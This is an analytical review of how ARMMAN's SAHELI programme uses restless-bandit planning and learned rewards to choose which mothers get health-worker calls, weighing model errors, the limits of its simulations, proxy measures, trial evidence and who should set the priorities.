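In tests on ARMMAN data, Shah and colleagues treated these estimates as the truth and trained models to predict them from registration details. Models trained for accuracy scored 0.04 and 0.10 on a scale where 0 means making no calls and 1 means planning with perfect predictions. Decision-focused learning, which trains the model on how much listening the resulting calls produce, scored up to 0.62. Errors in the predicted probabilities can therefore remove nearly all the benefit of planning.

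The choice of training method also changes who gets help, even before any manager gives a directive. Wang and colleagues trained two models on the same records, one for accuracy and one for good decisions. The accuracy-trained model selected mothers who were 24 weeks pregnant on average, 30% of whom had enrolled at a hospital. For the decision-focused model, the figures were 17 weeks and 53%.

### How a reward absorbs the error

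Suppose a call raises the chance of listening by 0.2 for both low-risk and high-risk mothers, but the model estimates 0.3 for the low-risk group. The planner assigns all the calls to that group. The manager values both groups equally, knows from experience that calls help both equally, and asks for an even split.

To make the two groups' indices equal, the learner has to solve 0.3 × w_L = 0.2 × w_H, where w_L and w_H are the worths of engagement in the low-risk and high-risk groups. It concludes that the manager values a high-risk mother's engagement 1.5 times as much. In this one-week case,

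learned worth = true worth × true effect / estimated effect

up to a common scale. The calls come out as the manager wanted, because the error in the reward cancels the error in the model. But if ARMMAN later collects better data and corrects the 0.3 to 0.2, high-risk mothers will have indices 1.5 times as high as everyone else's and get all the calls. Improving the model would make the plan worse.

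A manager who trusted the model and valued high-risk mothers 1.5 times as much would have given the same directive, so the learner can't separate a belief about effects from a judgement of worth. Jain and colleagues give both kinds of reason for their risk directive, writing that low-risk mothers have other resources and that a call achieves very little for them. If the second reason means that a call has little effect on whether these mothers listen, ARMMAN should correct the transition probabilities and leave the reward unchanged. If it means that a call does little for their health, it belongs in the reward.

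### Why a what-if simulation misses it

The forecast that the manager sees before approving a new reward uses the same 0.3. Suppose the manager is considering whether to move 20 calls from low-risk to high-risk mothers:

| | In the simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners lost among low-risk mothers | 6 | 4 |
| Listeners gained among high-risk mothers | 4 | 4 |
| Net change | −2 | 0 |

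The manager sees a downside that doesn't exist and may reject a harmless change. The simulation can show what the plan would do if the model were right, so it can help catch a badly worded directive but not an effect that the model gets wrong.

Shah and colleagues give an extreme example of a plan that fails when the model is wrong. In the model, a single call makes a mother start listening and never stop, but in reality calls have no effect on her. A plan to call her whenever she isn't listening should need one call, but it makes one every week. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total is 10 calls instead of 1. (The paper reports a 100-fold overshoot, apparently because it compares a discounted total with a weekly budget.) At ARMMAN the weekly limit would still hold, so the wasted calls would replace calls to other mothers, though the rule of one call per mother would limit the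 damage.

Only real outcomes can expose such an error. By a standard calculation, ARMMAN could usually tell an effect of 0.2 from one of 0.3 by making about 190 calls to randomly chosen low-risk mothers and comparing their outcomes with those of a large group who got no calls. That is less than three weeks of calls in Mumbai. Checking all 40 clusters separately would take about two years, so ARMMAN could realistically test the effect for the groups named in a directive, but not for every kind of mother.

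### What the records leave out

A directive can use only categories that the program can compute. In Jain and colleagues' account, the staff's complaint was about the risk of pregnancy complications, but the risk score counts education, income and phone ownership. A well-educated mother with a good income and her own phone scores 0 even if she has had several miscarriages. The record includes earlier miscarriages, so a manager could ask for a category that uses them. ARMMAN has found that the score correlates highly with later health outcomes, which supports using it on average, though it still misses the risk from this mother's miscarriages.

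If the category wrongly counts a mother as low-risk, the what-if chart will too. It would help to show the manager a few anonymised records of mothers who would lose their calls, because a miscarriage that is easy to notice in a record can't be seen in the chart's totals.

ARMMAN doesn't record caste or religion. This protects the mothers' privacy, but it means nobody can direct the program to correct an imbalance between castes, or tell whether a directive has caused one. Instead, Wang and colleagues worked with field experts to check education and income as signs of social disadvantage.

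### Do mothers influence one another?

The model assumes that calling one mother doesn't change any other mother's chance of listening. Mate and colleagues saw no evidence of a social network among the participants, which is one reason they didn't use outreach methods that depend on well-connected people. But health workers sign up some mothers door to door, so neighbours may well be in the programme together.

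Suppose a call raises a mother's chance of listening by 0.2 and the chance for each of three neighbours by 0.05. The call then adds 0.35 expected listeners, but the planner counts only 0.2. If mothers in one group live closer together than mothers in other groups, the planner will undervalue calls to that group, and a learned reward may again reflect this error. Influence between neighbours would also make the trials understate the effect of calls, because some of the benefit would reach the comparison group. None of the reward-learning methods for the calling programme accounts for influence between neighbours.

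### Is thirty seconds of listening a benefit?

The 30-second threshold for engagement is low. The average message lasts one minute according to Mate and colleagues, and 115 seconds according to Wang and colleagues. By the second figure, a mother can pass the threshold after hearing about a quarter of one message.

The record also doesn't show who listened. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, 14% to 18% of the selected mothers used a phone that belonged to their husband or family. Not owning the phone adds a point to the risk score, so the measure is least reliable for the group that the risk directive favours.

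Another week of listening is probably worth less to a mother who already listens often, because the messages repeat the important advice and she has probably heard it. Dasgupta and colleagues use this to explain why the third cohort of their health trial, where listening was already high, showed no clear benefit. The eight-state model that Jain and colleagues tested addresses the same concern by including a record of the past three weeks. A learned reward can change how much each mother's engagement counts, but if engagement is a poor measure of benefit, the planner will optimise the wrong quantity, most strongly for the mothers given the most weight.

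### Can the manager judge the result?

Every method needs an expert who can either foresee what an instruction will do or recognise a good result in a forecast. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) explain that this is hard because a reward function can be judged only by the policy it produces, and because requests such as "prioritize older individuals" are vague. They expect the resulting judgements to stay noisy no matter how many a programme collects.

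Their method fine-tunes a language model to write reward functions, using comparisons between pairs of candidates. If q is the recorded probability that one candidate is better, training assumes the least favourable probability between

q − √(ρq(1 − q)) and q + √(ρq(1 − q))

where ρ sets the amount of caution and the range stops at 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.1, a preference of 0.7 could be anything from about 0.55 to 0.85, so the model learns little from it. A preference of 0.99 could only fall to about 0.96. The method therefore protects well against hesitant mistakes but hardly at all against confident ones, and a manager who has just studied a misleading forecast may be very confident.

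In simulations based on ARMMAN's programme, the method handled noisy preferences better than earlier versions of the same training technique. But a language model replaced the human judge, so the tests don't show how well a manager would do. Jain and colleagues say that more service call managers in different states need to try WHIRL before ARMMAN can deploy it. No study with several managers seems to have appeared since.

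### Who may set the priorities?

Even a manager who foresees everything may not have the right to decide whose engagement is worth more. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some mothers will lose calls they would otherwise have had. They argue that the new calls match the expert's preferences better and that the expert approves the forecast first. This addresses the worry about mistakes, but they are still assuming that the expert is entitled to decide.

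There is a reasonable case for letting the manager set the priorities. Somebody has to decide how to divide the calls, and the default reward is no more neutral than any other, since it favours mothers whose behaviour is easy to change. The manager knows the programme, and ARMMAN is responsible for it. Letting the staff choose seems better than using whichever reward the programmers found simplest.

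But the mothers agreed only to join the programme and have no say in how it ranks them. If managers in two states give different directives, similar mothers will have different chances of a call because of where they live. A single directive now redirects thousands of calls, whereas a health worker's preferences affect only that worker's own list.

A mother who loses priority still gets the automated messages, and she can request a call for free by ringing and hanging up. In each of the two groups that ARMMAN called in the 2021 trial, mothers requested less than a tenth as many calls as ARMMAN initiated. Unfortunately, a mother who has lost interest in the messages is unlikely to ask for help with them. ARMMAN could survey mothers about the priorities, much as the PROGRESA researchers used a survey of Mexican residents, and publish each directive with the reason for it.

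### Two trials of the planner

ARMMAN's field trials measured "engagement drops". The count rises by one for each later week in which a mother who was listening at the start doesn't listen, and falls by one for each later week in which a mother who wasn't listening at the start does. Each drop prevented is therefore one more week of listening.

The first trial began in April 2021 and followed 23,003 mothers for seven weeks. It randomly assigned each mother to a group that got no calls initiated by ARMMAN, a group that ARMMAN called in order of enrolment, or a group in which ARMMAN used the Whittle index to choose whom to call. Each called group got about 225 calls a week, and the callers didn't know which group a mother was in. A later trial compared a model trained for accuracy with a decision-focused one. It included 9,000 mothers, and each called group got 300 calls a week for six weeks.

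| | 2021 trial | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Drops in the group without these calls | 1,944 | 1,765 |
| Prevented by calling in order of enrolment | 101 (5%) | not tested |
| Prevented by the index, accuracy-trained | 622 (32%) | 181 (10%) |
| Prevented by the index, decision-focused | not tested | 560 (31%) |

In the 2021 trial, the index beat making no calls (p = 0.044). The comparison with the same number of calls in a fixed order is more informative, and it was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.098). Verma and colleagues report no p-values for the later trial in their account of the project.

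The percentages make the effect look larger than it is because they compare drops, and a drop is a net change from the starting level. The 2021 comparison group began with 3,661 listeners, so its members listened for about 23,700 weeks in all. An extra 622 weeks is an increase of about 2.6%. That is still a good result for roughly 1,600 calls, at about 0.4 extra weeks of listening per call.

The accuracy-trained planner prevented only about 0.1 drops per call in the later trial. The two trials had different groups and models, and ARMMAN called a much larger share of each group in the later one, so some decline was likely. But a fourfold difference between two trials in the same programme is a reason not to treat the effect of a call as known and stable.

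Both trials support using a restless bandit to raise listening. But they provide little evidence about rewards learned from directives, which are meant to move calls away from the mothers with the highest default indices.

### From listening to health

The third trial was the health study in which the called mothers did better on calcium, iron and birth weight. Each week the planner also chose mothers in the comparison group, but nobody phoned them, so the researchers could compare similar mothers. They selected 4,495 mothers in each group. In the called group, 3,469 answered the health worker's call. The survey was only for mothers who gave birth after the calling period, which left 1,496 in the called group and 1,901 in the comparison group. Of these, 701 and 850 took part, and the researchers matched them in pairs with nearly equal Whittle indices. The interviewers didn't know who had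 received a call.

Leaving out the mothers who didn't answer the call may explain much of the result. About 47% of the eligible called mothers took part in the survey, compared with 45% of the others. If the calls themselves didn't affect participation, roughly a fifth of the surveyed comparison mothers were women who would not have answered a call. If only 10% of those women took calcium, the rate in the rest of the comparison group would be 28%, rather than the 24% reported for the whole group, and much closer to the 31% in the called group.

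*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) reported on an earlier survey that included such women. It reported evidence that mothers understood key health issues better, but the 2025 paper describes those findings as positive trends without firm statistical significance. The two studies also used different questions and matched the mothers differently, so the change in which women were included may not be the only reason for the stronger result.

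Answers to the birth-weight question count only if they are 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more, so a mother who correctly remembers a weight of 2.3 gets no credit. The paper still treats the result as a sign of knowledge. In both groups, 99% of mothers said they knew the weight, so the difference between the groups is in how heavy the babies were, or how heavy their mothers said they were. A real effect on birth weight would matter more than better recall, but it needs stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.008, which a strict correction for 22 questions raises to about 0.18.

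Verma and colleagues present the three results as findings of a study with 34,453 mothers, but don't mention that the figures come from the first two cohorts or that the third showed no clear difference. They also call the iron result significant at p = 0.098. The trial is a serious attempt to measure health behaviour, but it gives only weak evidence that the calls improved it.

### Lessons from five years of SAHELI

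SAHELI went into regular use in April 2022 and had served more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in the summer of 2025. Verma and colleagues draw five lessons from it:

1. Judge a prediction model by the decisions it leads to, not by its accuracy.
2. Build the limit on resources into the model from the start.
3. Measure health behaviour as well as easy substitutes such as listening.
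4. Use AI to support health workers. The program supplies the schedule, and people supply empathy, cultural sensitivity and advice.
5. Test the whole system together with the non-profit. Problems found this way led to better communication, clearer documentation and tighter test goals.

Judging models by their decisions creates a problem when rewards are learned. Decision-focused training adjusts a model's transition probabilities to produce good decisions under the default reward, even if this makes them less accurate. If a manager's directive then changes the reward, those adjustments may no longer help, and ARMMAN would have to retrain the model. WHIRL doesn't address this problem because it holds the probabilities fixed while it learns the reward.

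None of the five lessons is about who should choose the reward or how. Verma and colleagues mention steering the planner with a language model only as follow-on research, and they don't describe using it with real mothers.
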